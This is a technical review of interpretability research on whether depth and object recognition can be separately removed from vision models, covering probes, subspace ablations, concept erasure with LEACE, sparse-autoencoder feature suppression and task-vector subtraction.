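Most evidence about depth in vision models comes from reading it out of undamaged models. Researchers have rarely tried to remove it, partly because a localizer for depth is hard to design when every photograph of a scene contains depth. Most image encoders also don't output depth, so researchers have to train a readout before they can measure how damage affects depth estimates. The results then depend on the readout as well as the encoder.

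### Reading depth from a frozen encoder

El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, compared encoders trained in very different ways. They froze each encoder and trained a decoder on activity from several of its layers to predict the distance of every pixel. They chose this decoder over a linear probe because they saw no reason for an encoder to represent three-dimensional properties linearly.

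DINOv2, an encoder trained on unlabelled photographs, gave the best depth predictions, with details as fine as a cow's ear. CLIP's predictions were blurry and mostly followed rough rules, such as that the floor is close. CLIP recognises a very wide range of objects, so good recognition evidently does not require depth information that is easy to read out. Poor readout also does not prove that a network cannot estimate depth. MiDaS, which was trained to estimate depth, scored below the best self-supervised encoders and only about as well as encoders trained to classify.

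Encoders that did well on depth also did well on surface direction, with correlations above 0.82 across models. Within DINOv2, however, errors on the two tasks had a correlation of only 0.37 across images and 0.13 across pixels. El Banani and colleagues suggest that the tasks rely on different visual cues. A strong correlation across models therefore does not show that two abilities would fail together within one model.

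The choice of readout affects the depth score. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of readout on each of three encoders in *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*. The table gives the share of pixels in indoor scenes whose predicted distance was within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance.

| Encoder | Linear probe | MLP on single patches | Decoder that combines patches |
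|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 91.6% | 93.3% | 94.8% |
| iBOT | 82.0% | 83.8% | 85.2% |
| MAE | 60.3% | 63.9% | 70.2% |

MAE is trained to fill in hidden patches of a picture. The largest readout improved on the linear probe by 10 points for MAE, but only 3 for DINOv2. Zhou, Zou and colleagues conclude that MAE spreads its depth information over many patches. But a readout that can combine patches may also compute distances from the edges and textures that MAE encodes.

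A probe can predict depth partly from information that the encoder did not learn. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, probed a vision transformer trained only to classify images. A linear probe predicted the average distance of each patch with an error of 0.88 metres at the best layers, only about a fifth lower than the error of about 1.1 metres on an untrained copy with random weights. Even an untrained transformer encodes the position of each patch, and the lower part of an indoor photograph usually shows nearer surfaces, so the probe can use position to estimate distance.

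Even a probe that clearly outperforms this baseline does not show that the encoder uses depth to name objects. The depth information may be a by-product of features that help the encoder name objects in other ways.

### Deleting the directions that a probe uses

Sanghavi tried to go further by deleting the direction that the probe reads. If *h* is a patch's list of numbers, *w* the probe's weights and *b* a constant, the probe predicts:

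*depth = w·h + b*

Deleting the part of *h* along *w* raised the error by 49% to 165%, depending on the layer, while deleting a random direction hardly changed it in most layers. Sanghavi concludes that depth is concentrated in a single direction.

Deleting the direction a probe reads would raise its error in any network, because *w·h* becomes zero for every patch and the probe predicts *b* everywhere. The size of the increase mostly reflects how bad a guess *b* is. The probes at layers 5 and 6 were equally accurate before the deletion, but predicting the constant left an error of 2.29 metres at one and 1.31 metres at the other. Sanghavi responds to the objection that the test is circular by showing that the error rises smoothly as more of the direction is deleted, but gradually shrinking a probe's only input would do this anyway. Training a new probe after the deletion would show whether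 depth was still readable from the other 767 dimensions.

The experiment by Zhou, Zou and colleagues has a similar weakness. They joined the activity of four layers and deleted the directions their linear probe relied on most. The share of accurate pixels then fell below 18% for all three encoders, but they measured this with the original probe, so the result shows only which directions that probe used.

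For MAE, keeping only the 32 most important directions preserved over 98% of the linear probe's score. For DINOv2, this took at least 64. The joined activity has 4,096 dimensions, so nearly all the depth information that a linear probe can recover fits into about 1% or 2% of them. It might therefore be possible to remove that information without changing most of the encoder's activity.

An intervention gives better evidence of whether a network uses a signal when the rest of the network runs afterwards. Sanghavi took 20 pairs of pictures with very different depths and replaced one picture's value along the depth direction with the other's. After a change in the middle layers, 76% of the effect on the probe's prediction remained one layer later. After a change in an early layer, the effect fell below 5% within two layers. Sanghavi infers that the network partly recomputes depth at each layer.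 If so, the effect of a deletion at a single early layer would probably not last.

An image generator provides better evidence that a model uses depth. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) reports a linear representation of relative depth in Stable Diffusion, which was trained only on flat images. The representation appeared early in the process that turns noise into a picture, and changing it changed the finished picture. The model therefore uses depth to compose a scene, though it might still be able to draw recognisable objects without that representation.

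### Units that prefer certain distances

Researchers have also ablated individual units in a network that only estimates depth (You, Tsai and colleagues, 2021, *Towards Interpretable Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*). They divided distance into 64 ranges and recorded how strongly units near the output responded to each. They then applied the selectivity index that Morcos and colleagues had used for categories to these distance ranges. The units averaged 0.43 on test pictures, compared with about 0.33 expected from random responses, so most were only mildly selective.

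You et al. removed 128 depth units one after another. Accuracy fell faster when they started with the most selective units than with the least selective. Morcos et al. had found no such relationship in image classifiers. The results may differ because the depth units were close to the output, where a preference for one distance can directly affect the answer.

In another test, You and colleagues replaced each of these units' responses at every pixel with the unit's average response to the true distance there. Although this gave the network information about the right answer, the share of accurate pixels fell from 84.9% to 77.9%, which suggests that the units did more than signal a distance. In a second network, which they had trained to give each unit its own preferred range of distances, the same replacement raised the share from 86.1% to 94.7%. So even in a network devoted to depth, units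 did not specialize very cleanly by distance unless they were trained to.

Neither network could name objects, so the ablation cannot show whether depth-selective units are dispensable for recognition.

### Learned features for depth, segmentation and naming

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, compared the features of DINOv2 that serve different tasks. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and describes each patch as a weighted sum of a few of them. Theirs had 32,000 directions, which they call concepts, and used about eight per patch. For each task they trained a linear probe on DINOv2, then scored the concepts:

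*importance = average activation × (concept direction · probe weights)*

A concept with an average activation of 0.2 and an alignment of 3 with the probe's weights contributes 0.6 to the answer.

Classification drew on the largest part of the dictionary and depth on the smallest, though Fel and colleagues note that classification may use more concepts because its probe has so many outputs. They say that the concepts used for different tasks often overlapped only minimally, but they base this on a map of the concepts coloured by importance. The share of top depth concepts that also rank highly for classification would be a better measure of overlap.

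The top 50 concepts for segmentation all responded along the edges of objects. For many categories, one of the top three concepts for classification responded everywhere except on the object, yet stopped responding when the object was removed.

Fel and colleagues sorted the depth concepts by altering photographs in five ways, such as blurring them or warping their perspective, and recording which concepts changed. They found three families: one responded to perspective, such as converging lines, another to shadows and gradual changes in lighting, and a third to abrupt changes in texture or fine detail. Many concepts mixed these cues. Removing only the shadow concepts might do little damage to depth perception, because perspective and texture would still indicate how far away things are.

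Fel and colleagues suggest that each task has its own low-dimensional region of the concept space, because the top 100 concepts for a task resembled one another more than random concepts did. But selecting concepts for their alignment with the same probe direction would produce some of this resemblance by itself. Two otherwise unrelated concepts that each have a cosine of 0.5 with that direction will have a cosine of about 0.25 with each other. Concepts selected for their alignment with an arbitrary direction would be a fairer comparison.

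The paper's other results fit poorly with separate modules. Concepts that were active together did not form distinct groups, and their joint activity looked distributed. Tasks may therefore use different concepts without those concepts belonging to separate systems. The importance scores also describe what a probe uses from DINOv2's output, not which concepts the earlier layers needed to compute that output.

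### Networks trained on distance or on categories

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* that networks trained only on depth and networks trained only on recognition mostly develop alike, which suggests that the two abilities do not need very different features. They generated up to 100 million pictures, each showing one object at a random position, distance and angle against a random background. They then trained copies of the same convolutional network to output different things, such as the object's distance, its rotation or which of 117 categories it belonged to.

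One study compared networks trained on different tasks by checking whether they treated the same pictures as similar. In the early and middle layers, these networks often differed no more than networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. Clear differences appeared only in the last few layers. The network trained on distance alone also predicted activity in the primate ventral stream almost as well as one trained on every task, with scores of 0.399 and 0.411.

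Variety in the training pictures seems to explain part of this. Object category was easier to decode from the middle layers of a network trained to estimate distance when its training pictures included many categories instead of one. This makes sense because a small image could show a small object nearby or a large one far away, and knowing what the object is helps to tell which.

The result is evidence against separate early processing for depth and recognition, but the tasks were simpler than a depth benchmark. Each picture required one distance, whereas a depth map requires one for every pixel. Xie and colleagues also acknowledge that their comparison may miss subtle differences. It could easily miss a depth subspace with 1% or 2% of a layer's dimensions.

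Training on the same pictures may have made the networks more alike than encoders usually are. In *GRAFT*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) visualised the activity of three encoders: DINOv2, SigLIP 2 (a vision-language encoder) and MASt3R (which specialises in three-dimensional geometry). The activity looked different from the shallowest layers onwards. However, the three encoders differ in both training data and training task, and the visualisation covered only three photographs.

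### Middle layers for depth, late layers for categories

Within one encoder, depth and categories are easiest to decode at different layers. Zhou, Zou and colleagues found that DINOv2's middle layers gave the best depth predictions. In the last layers, depth predictions got worse while segmentation, which requires naming what each pixel shows, got better.

Reading from a middle layer is equivalent to deleting all the layers after it. The shortened encoder is better at depth but worse at segmentation than the full one. This crossed pattern implies that the late layers help segmentation at the expense of depth. The reverse ablation is impossible because deleting the early layers would leave the late ones without usable input.

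Sanghavi's classifier showed a similar decline, with the depth error rising from 0.88 metres at layer 8 to 0.99 at layer 12. Sanghavi also reports that boundaries between objects become readable two or three layers before depth does. The better evidence for this is at layer 3, where boundary detection was close to its best while the depth error was still 1.08 metres. Comparing the best layer for each task does not establish the gap, because the depth error was already 0.88 metres at layer 5, where boundary detection peaked.

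Fine-tuning also changes late layers more than early ones. *ViT-Split* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapted copies of a 12-layer DINOv2 to segmentation and to object detection. Activity in roughly the first six layers still looked alike across the copies, while activity in later layers diverged. The comparison did not include depth and relied mostly on visual inspection.

Early layers may provide simple features that many tasks share, such as edge orientation. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) gave encoders images of stripes at 36 angles and measured how strongly orientation shaped each layer's activity. They also trained simple readouts for nine tasks, including depth, classification and pose. DINOv3 kept a strong orientation pattern through its middle layers and did best overall. AIMv2, an encoder that learns by predicting a sequence of image patches and text, lost the pattern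 earliest and did worst.

Mohan and colleagues did not ablate the orientation-selective units, so this is a correlation across six encoders that differ in many other ways. Their results also show that a successful probe can reveal little about what a layer mainly represents. Orientation remained almost perfectly readable at every layer, including those where it no longer strongly influenced which patterns the encoder treated as similar. Depth could likewise be readable in a layer that mainly represents something else.

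The single-task scores show another crossed pattern, with MAE better than AIMv2 at depth (58.6% of pixels accurate against 49.1%) but worse at classification (74.2% against 88.3%). Training can evidently favour either ability, but these scores don't show whether damage to one trained encoder could do the same. The depth scores should also be interpreted cautiously, because Mohan and colleagues obtained 62.9% for the same DINOv2 model that scored 91.6% with the linear probe of Zhou, Zou and colleagues, who used four layers at once.

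### The missing ablation

A short search found no experiment that removes depth from a trained vision model and then measures recognition, or the reverse. The methods for such an experiment already exist. The NYUv2 dataset would suit it because its photographs have both measured distances and object labels, so the same images could test both abilities.

A researcher could train a linear probe to read depth from a middle layer of DINOv2, delete the directions it uses, and train another probe on what remains. They would repeat this until new probes did no better than one given only each patch's position, which would remove the depth information that a linear probe can read. They would then run the later layers on the altered activity and delete depth again wherever it reappeared. Then they would train new readouts for depth and for object names on held-out pictures. The depth readout should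 be able to combine patches, since a linear one could miss depth information that survived in another form.

The control would delete the same number of random directions, matched to carry a similar amount of the layer's activity. Without this match, random directions would usually carry less activity, and deleting them would make it too easy for the depth ablation to look selective. If depth fell to the position-only baseline while naming fell no further than in the control, the encoder would have lost depth selectively.

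To show a double dissociation, the researcher would also delete the directions that distinguish categories, then test how well the model still estimates depth. This could be harder than deleting depth. Depth may need only a few dozen directions, but a probe for 1,000 categories can use nearly every dimension of a layer, so deleting them all would leave almost nothing. Using fewer categories would avoid that problem. Depth estimates might still get worse, though, because an object's familiar size is a clue to its distance.

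## Separate subspaces inside shared neurons

Removing the directions in a layer's activity that carry depth, one at a time, can leave object naming intact only if object naming uses different directions. The two abilities may use different directions even when every unit in the layer serves both.

### Two messages in two units

Suppose two units carry two messages, *a* for a ball's speed and *b* for its distance, in mixed form:

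*h₁ = (a + b)/√2*
*h₂ = (a − b)/√2*

Later layers recover *a* as (*h₁* + *h₂*)/√2 and *b* as (*h₁* − *h₂*)/√2. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, the units' values are 2.83 and 1.41. If an ablation sets only the first unit to zero, later layers get 1 for *a* and −1 for *b*. If it sets only the second unit to zero, they get 2 for both. Either ablation corrupts both *a* and *b*, so a researcher who ablated units would conclude that speed and distance can't fail separately.

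Removing the direction (1, 1)/√2 instead deletes *a* and leaves *b*. The activity along this direction is (*h₁* + *h₂*)/√2, which equals *a*. Subtracting it leaves *b*/√2 in the first unit and −*b*/√2 in the second, or 0.71 and −0.71, so later layers recover 0 for *a* and still recover 1 for *b*. Removing the direction (1, −1)/√2 deletes *b* and leaves *a*. Together, the two removals produce a perfect double dissociation in a layer where neither unit specialises.

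The two directions in this example are perpendicular, but they need not be. Suppose instead that:

*h₁ = a + 0.6b*
*h₂ = 0.8b*

Later layers can recover *b* as 1.25*h₂* and *a* as *h₁* − 0.75*h₂*. With the same messages, the units' values are 3.6 and 0.8. Setting *h₁* to zero destroys *a* and preserves *b*, but setting *h₂* to zero destroys *b* and changes *a* from 3 to 3.6. No other pair of perpendicular directions separates the messages cleanly. A researcher can still separate them by computing *a* and *b* from the units' values, setting one of the messages to zero, and converting the result back into unit values.

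### Distributed coding and superposition

In both examples, at least one message is distributed, because more than one unit carries it. Superposition is a different property, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied it in small networks trained on synthetic data. The networks could represent features in superposition when the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually inactive. The features then interfered with each other, and the network had to filter out the interference with non-linear units.

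For example, two units can represent three features along directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, its readout is 1 and the other two readouts are −0.5. A unit that outputs zero for negative values removes this interference. But when two features are both active at strength 1, each has a readout of only 0.5. Deleting the first feature's direction also weakens the other two, reducing each one's readout from 1 to 0.75 when it is active alone. Superposition can therefore make it impossible to remove one feature without weakening others.

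Neither property determines whether two abilities can fail separately. The first two-unit layer distributes both messages across its two units and still allows a double dissociation. But if naming and depth depended on the same message about an object's outline, removing that message would impair both, even if a single unit carried it.

### Three nested tests

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turned this distinction into a series of tests. They multiply a layer's activity, *h*, by a square matrix, *Q*, and divide the result into three blocks:

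*Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_rest]*

The first block should support ability A and the second ability B. The third holds everything else. The tests differ in what *Q* may do:

- In the unit test, *Q* can only reorder the units, so each unit goes into one block.
- In the rotation test, *Q* can rotate the activity, which allows any perpendicular directions.
- In the linear test, *Q* can be any invertible matrix with a limited condition number, so the directions need not be perpendicular.

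The condition number is the largest factor by which *Q* stretches any direction, divided by the smallest. It is 1 for a rotation and 2 for the matrix that separates the messages in the second two-unit example.

For small recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues trained *Q* together with two linear readouts, so that the first block alone was enough to perform task A and the second block alone was enough for task B. They then set one block to zero at every time step, converted the activity back with the inverse of *Q*, and let the network continue. They summarised the damage with a double dissociation index:

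*DDI = max(min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0)*

Here *s₁* and *s₂* are the losses of accuracy on the two targeted tasks, and *c₁* and *c₂* are the losses on the tasks that should be unaffected. A high index requires both targeted losses to be large and both unintended losses to be small. The training objective did not directly reward sparing the other task, but Saha and colleagues used the selective losses to choose which version of *Q* to keep, so they measured the final index on separate trials.

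### Motion and colour in a recurrent network

One of their experiments used ten recurrent networks with 256 units each. At every time step, a network received a noisy number for motion, another for colour, and a signal indicating which to judge. It then had to report the direction of motion or the colour, each with two possible answers. The table gives average accuracy after removing blocks they found with the linear test.

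| Block removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The targeted losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the larger unintended loss is 3.6 points, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing would score 50%, so removing the motion block reduced motion judgements almost to chance. Each damaged network also outperforms the other on one task, which rules out a single resource that benefits both tasks. The last row shows that both judgements also depend on activity outside the two blocks, so the separation is incomplete.

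The unit and rotation tests produced an index near zero, whatever the block size. The linear test worked best with at least 15 to 20 dimensions per block. Single directions were not enough, even when they were highly informative. Saha and colleagues found one direction that predicted the strength of the motion signal with an R² of 0.77 and another that predicted colour with an R² of 0.76. The two were nearly perpendicular, but deleting either changed accuracy by less than half a point. Deleting only the direction that best predicts depth in a vision model could produce a similarly misleading null result.

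These networks received motion as a number, so they did not have to detect it in a video. The experiment shows how a network can keep two judgements separate, but not whether a video encoder does so.

### Why some networks specialise by unit

Whether separate functions end up in separate units depends partly on which values a unit can output. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained recurrent networks on 15 simple tasks, such as responding in the direction of a stimulus, in the opposite direction, or after a delay. The networks used the same patterns of activity for steps that several tasks required, such as remembering a direction.

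In networks whose units could output only positive values, clusters of units carried out these steps. Switching off one cluster impaired only tasks with a delayed response, so the parts that could be impaired separately were steps shared by several tasks rather than whole tasks. Driscoll and colleagues also trained networks nearly ten times larger on two tasks and found that the tasks still shared patterns of activity, so a shortage of units could not explain the sharing.

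Driscoll and colleagues also found similar clusters in networks that used the tanh function, which gives outputs between −1 and 1, but these clusters did not line up with individual units. They argue that a network keeps potentially conflicting steps apart by using perpendicular directions, and that this favours separate units when outputs can't be negative. For example, the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) across two units are perpendicular because their product, 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1), is zero. Without negative values, two patterns can have a product of zero only if no unit is active in both.

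This may help explain why single units mattered more than random directions in the convolutional classifiers that Zhou and colleagues studied, where units output zero in place of negative values. Values in a transformer's residual stream can be positive or negative, so there is less reason to expect its functions to be kept in separate units.

Saha and colleagues applied their tests to both kinds of network after training them on 11 tasks. They chose two tasks that seem to require different computations. One was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. They first compared how much each unit's activity varied during the two tasks:

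*specialisation = (V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)*

*V* is the variance of the unit's activity in a task. A unit with a variance of 3 in task A and 1 in task B scores 0.5. In networks with only positive outputs, which used a function called softplus, 74% of units scored above 0.5 or below −0.5. In tanh networks, only 30% did. The researchers who devised the tasks had concluded from such measurements that tanh networks lack clusters of specialised units. The ablations gave these double dissociation indices:

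| What the ablation could separate | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units, ranked by specialisation | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Perpendicular subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for a better division of the tanh network's units raised the index only to 0.08. The network's two tasks can therefore fail separately, though no division of its units shows this clearly. The softplus network's drop from 0.73 to 0.70 comes from imperfect training of *Q*, because the linear test allows every rotation.

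The two tasks never occurred in the same trial, and the network received a cue indicating the current task. This makes separation easier, as it did when faces and objects appeared in different pictures. The motion and colour experiment is harder in this respect because every trial contained both signals.

### Content and style in vision models

For trained vision models, Saha and colleagues tested whether a picture's content, meaning its objects and their layout, occupies different directions from its style, meaning its textures and colours. They repainted 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings, which gave 640,000 training pictures. For each picture, one partner showed the same scene in another style and another showed a different scene in the same style. They trained the content block with this loss, averaged over pictures:

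*L = −log [exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)]*

*s⁺* is the similarity between a picture and its content partner within the block, *sⱼ* is the picture's similarity to each comparison picture, and *τ* controls how strongly the loss depends on the most similar comparison pictures. The loss falls when the picture becomes more similar to its partner and less similar to the comparison pictures. The style block has a corresponding loss that uses style partners.

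The test set combined 100 new scenes with 100 new styles, so each picture shared its content with 99 others and its style with another 99. For every picture, Saha and colleagues found the 99 nearest pictures in each block. The style ratio is the share of neighbours with the same style in the style block, divided by that share in the content block. For example, shares of 48% and 3% would give a ratio of 16. The content ratio is the share of neighbours with the same content in the content block, divided by that share in the style block. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

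| Model | Style ratio, units | Content ratio, units | Style ratio, linear map | Content ratio, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base | 1.1 | 1.0 | 16.1 | 5.3 |
| ViT-Base | 1.0 | 1.0 | 11.8 | 2.8 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 0.9 | 1.7 | 15.3 | 10.1 |
| DINO ViT-Base | 1.7 | 1.4 | 14.0 | 7.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In Swin-Base, a vision transformer that restricts attention to small windows, the units hardly separate content from style. Rotation gives ratios of 7.2 and 2.6, and the linear map separates content and style further. The result also holds for ConvNeXt, which is convolutional, so it is not specific to transformers. ResNets are the main exception, and retrieved style poorly from every block. Their style information may take a form that a linear map cannot separate.

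For pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with an elephant's skin, the content block tended to retrieve pictures with the same shape and the style block pictures with the same texture. This resembles the contrast between the patients DF and MS. In brain scans of four people, the style block better predicted activity in early visual areas, while the content block better predicted activity in areas involved in recognising objects.

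Saha and colleagues did not remove either block and test what the vision models could still do. They suggest deleting the content block and measuring whether object recognition gets worse while texture judgements do not. Until someone does this, the result shows separate representations in vision models but not a double dissociation of abilities.

Content and style also differ from the abilities this report covers. A photograph repainted in another style keeps its objects and their distances, so the information needed for recognition and depth would probably share one content block. Still pictures cannot test motion.

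### Whether a flexible map could create the separation

A sufficiently flexible map can make almost any network appear to have a chosen structure. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a map that can take any non-linear form can match any network's activity to the steps of any algorithm. In one experiment, they obtained a perfect match for language models with random weights, which could not perform the task. Their proof does not apply to linear maps, the only kind that Saha and colleagues used.

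Linear maps can still be quite flexible. Suppose two messages lie only 1 degree apart in a two-unit layer. A linear map can separate them, but its condition number must be about 115, because it must magnify a tiny difference between the units. Some of the maps in the vision experiments had condition numbers around 10,000, which in the two-unit case would be enough to separate directions about a hundredth of a degree apart. A separation that precise would be fragile and of little use for explaining how later layers work.

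Another weakness of the vision test is that a map can shrink style within the content block until it barely affects the distances between pictures. Nearest neighbours will then share content even though a probe could still decode style from the block. Swin-Base's ratios of 7.2 and 2.6 don't depend on such shrinking, because they come from a rotation, which cannot shrink anything. The results for recurrent networks don't depend on it either, because converting the activity back after the ablation cancels any rescaling within a block.

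Saha and colleagues ran several controls to check whether their method was too flexible. For each learned map in the motion and colour experiment, they generated 100 random maps that stretched the activity by the same factors but along different directions. The average index fell from 0.261 to 0.0009. This drop shows that the map's orientation matters, but a random map had little chance of finding the right directions anyway. Retraining the maps with shuffled targets gave an index of 0.010. Shuffling the content and style labels for Swin-Base similarly produced ratios close to 1.

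The shuffled-label control shows that the method does not find structure in noise. Two further pairs of tasks in the recurrent networks provide a harder test, because the tasks in each pair are real abilities that share most of their computation. The first pair was comparing two stimuli shown together and comparing them across a delay. The second was an ordinary comparison and one in which the network had to ignore part of its input. Even with the most favourable settings, the index was at most 0.05 for both pairs. The linear test can therefore find little separation when tasks overlap, which is the best evidence that the separation in the other pair was real.

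The corresponding control for vision models used pictures of handwritten digits in 100 styles. The method separated a digit's content from its style but not from its category. No method could have separated content from category, because knowing which digit a picture shows determines its category. Recognition and depth are less tightly related. For example, an object's familiar size can help indicate its distance. A control with two attributes related this loosely would be more informative. So would a control with an untrained vision model, because content and style are both present in the pixels before any learning.

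### Erasing a concept with LEACE

A developer may want to remove one ability without first finding a separate subspace for another. Concept erasure does this by changing a layer's activity so that a probe can no longer detect a chosen property. Earlier methods trained a probe, deleted its direction and repeated the process. Belrose and colleagues derived a direct formula in *LEACE* (2023), for "least-squares concept erasure". For a property that is either present or absent, it makes the average activity the same in both cases:

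*E′ = E − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (E − μ)*

*E* is the original activity, *μ* its average and *Σ* its covariance, which describes how the dimensions vary together. Multiplying by *Σ^−½* rescales the activity so that it varies equally in every direction. *P* selects the one direction that distinguishes the two cases, and *Σ^½* undoes the rescaling before the subtraction. Afterward, no new linear probe can do better than a constant guess on the data used to fit the formula. Among methods of this type, LEACE also changes the activity as little as possible. The guarantee about new probes is stronger than what can be shown by deleting one probe's direction and retesting that probe, as Sanghavi did for depth.

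The guarantee does not cover non-linear readouts. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that equal averages do not make the activity independent of the property, so a small non-linear network may still detect it. They applied LEACE to four vision encoders and 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. In every encoder, classifiers could still detect the erased attribute among pictures that matched on the other attribute. Similarly, according to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a cue can still affect an image classifier's decision when a linear probe can barely detect it any more.

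Erasure can also damage an ability that merely occurs alongside the target. Suppose a layer has one unit for whether a scene is outdoors and another for whether it is distant, each with a value of 0 or 1. In the training pictures, 90% of distant scenes and 10% of near ones are outdoors. The average activity for distant and near scenes then differs in both units, by 0.8 in the outdoor unit and by 1 in the distance unit. After LEACE, only one combination remains:

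*x = outdoors − 0.8 × distant*

Its average is 0.1 for both distant and near scenes, as required. But the two common kinds of picture are now hard to tell apart, because distant outdoor scenes have a value of 0.2 and near indoor scenes have 0. This makes it harder to name the scene, although the layer originally had a separate unit for that. Distance is also still readable among outdoor pictures, where distant scenes have a value of 0.2 and near ones have 1.

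He, Li and colleagues proved that this conflict arises whenever a task and an attribute are associated. Linear erasure must then either remove the task's linear signal or leave the attribute linearly readable among pictures with the same task label. Their alternative instead makes the averages equal within each task label. On chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, this method recovered most of the task accuracy that linear classifiers had lost. To ablate depth, researchers could use the same method or choose pictures in which each kind of object appears equally often at every distance.

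Even complete linear erasure at one layer may not last. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, tested this in a transformer that estimates a galaxy's redshift, a measure related to its distance, from images and brightness readings. They applied LEACE to the first layer's activity, averaged over all patches and readings, to erase linear information about how spread out each galaxy looked. A probe's R² for this property fell from 0.903 to 0, but returned to 0.909 after the next layer's attention, compared with 0.912 in the undamaged model. The later layer may have reconstructed the property from differences between patches, which an average doesn't show.

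The erasure still lowered the R² for redshift at the end of the encoder by 0.054, compared with 0.011 for an eraser fitted to shuffled labels, so the reconstructed information was not a full substitute. One attention head's output best predicted how spread out a galaxy looked, but removing that head had almost no effect on redshift estimates because the other heads carried the same information. In this case, erasing a direction revealed a dependence that removing one head did not.

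*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses erasure to test decisions more directly. The method removes concepts from a picture's representation, passes the altered representation to the vision model's final layers and checks whether the answer changes. Researchers could test an ability such as depth the same way, by erasing it and recording both the model's depth estimates and its object names.

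### Removing features with sparse autoencoders

LEACE needs labels for the property to erase, but a sparse autoencoder can find candidate directions without labels, as it did for the depth features that Fel and colleagues studied. To suppress one feature, a researcher subtracts its direction multiplied by its current strength. For example, if a feature for printed text has a strength of 4 on a picture, the researcher subtracts four times its direction. If the picture has no text, the strength is zero and nothing is subtracted.

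*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) used such features to control CLIP's output. Only 10% to 15% of units and features were steerable, but the autoencoders supplied thousands more steerable features than the original model had units. Suppressing selected features made CLIP more accurate on photographs with misleading words, and was the best defence at the time against attacks that use such words. It also helped on two other tests in which pictures contain distracting attributes. Suppression worked best in the middle layers.

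As in the attention-head experiments, better object naming on pictures with misleading words does not show that CLIP lost the ability to read. A direct test would suppress the same features and measure both word reading and object naming on ordinary pictures.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found useful features in a wider range of models by training autoencoders on the image encoder DINOv2, the image generator Stable Diffusion and the vision-language model LLaVA. DINOv2's features remained useful for classifying unfamiliar kinds of pictures, and changing Stable Diffusion's features altered the images it produced.

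Saha and colleagues' method is designed to find a whole subspace that supports a task, while an autoencoder divides activity into small features without regard to which task needs them. These features are usually much narrower than abilities, so if only the features for one depth cue were suppressed, the model could compensate by using other cues. Removing an ability would therefore require suppressing a large group of features together.

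The autoencoder's errors can also look like a deficit. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) strengthened the active features in CLIP to improve image classification, but this could reduce accuracy on kinds of pictures that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly. The method therefore leaves CLIP unchanged when reconstruction is unreliable. An ablation that replaces a layer's activity with a reconstruction lacking the depth features would also remove everything the autoencoder failed to capture. The fair baseline is therefore a model that runs on the full reconstruction, including the depth features.

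## Removing a visual ability by changing the weights

Removing a direction or feature from a layer's activity requires an extra step every time the model runs, and anyone with a copy of the weights can skip that step. A developer who releases a model may therefore prefer to change the weights instead. But some of these edits only hide an ability that the model still largely has.

### Subtracting a task

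The simplest edit is a subtraction, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2023 as part of a method called task arithmetic:

1. Train a copy of the model further on the unwanted task (this is called fine-tuning).
2. Subtract the original weights from the new ones. The difference is the task vector.
3. Subtract a multiple of the task vector from the original weights.

In symbols, where *θ₀* stands for the original weights, *τ* for the task vector and *λ* for the strength of the edit:

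*τ = θ_task − θ₀*
*θ_edited = θ₀ − λτ*

Suppose fine-tuning raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.58. Its entry in the task vector is 0.08, so subtracting the vector at strength 1 lowers the original weight to 0.42. Fine-tuning moved the weight in a direction that improved performance on the task, so moving it the other way should make performance worse.

The usual test uses the edit strength that lowers accuracy on the unwanted task the most while keeping at least 95% of the model's accuracy on a control task, usually ImageNet. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) reports a rerun of the original method on three versions of CLIP. Average accuracy on the unwanted tasks was 24.0%, 20.4% and 20.6% after the edit, and accuracy on the control task was 60.4%, 64.8% and 72.7%. The 95% rule guarantees the good control scores, as the stopping rule of Hufe and colleagues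 did, so the informative result is the low accuracy on the unwanted tasks.

*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) attributes the method's success to weight disentanglement, meaning that different directions in weight space affect the model's answers on different tasks. These directions are another kind of part, besides units, heads and subspaces of activity. Two task vectors can each change nearly every weight and still have separate effects, so successful subtraction does not imply that the tasks use different units.

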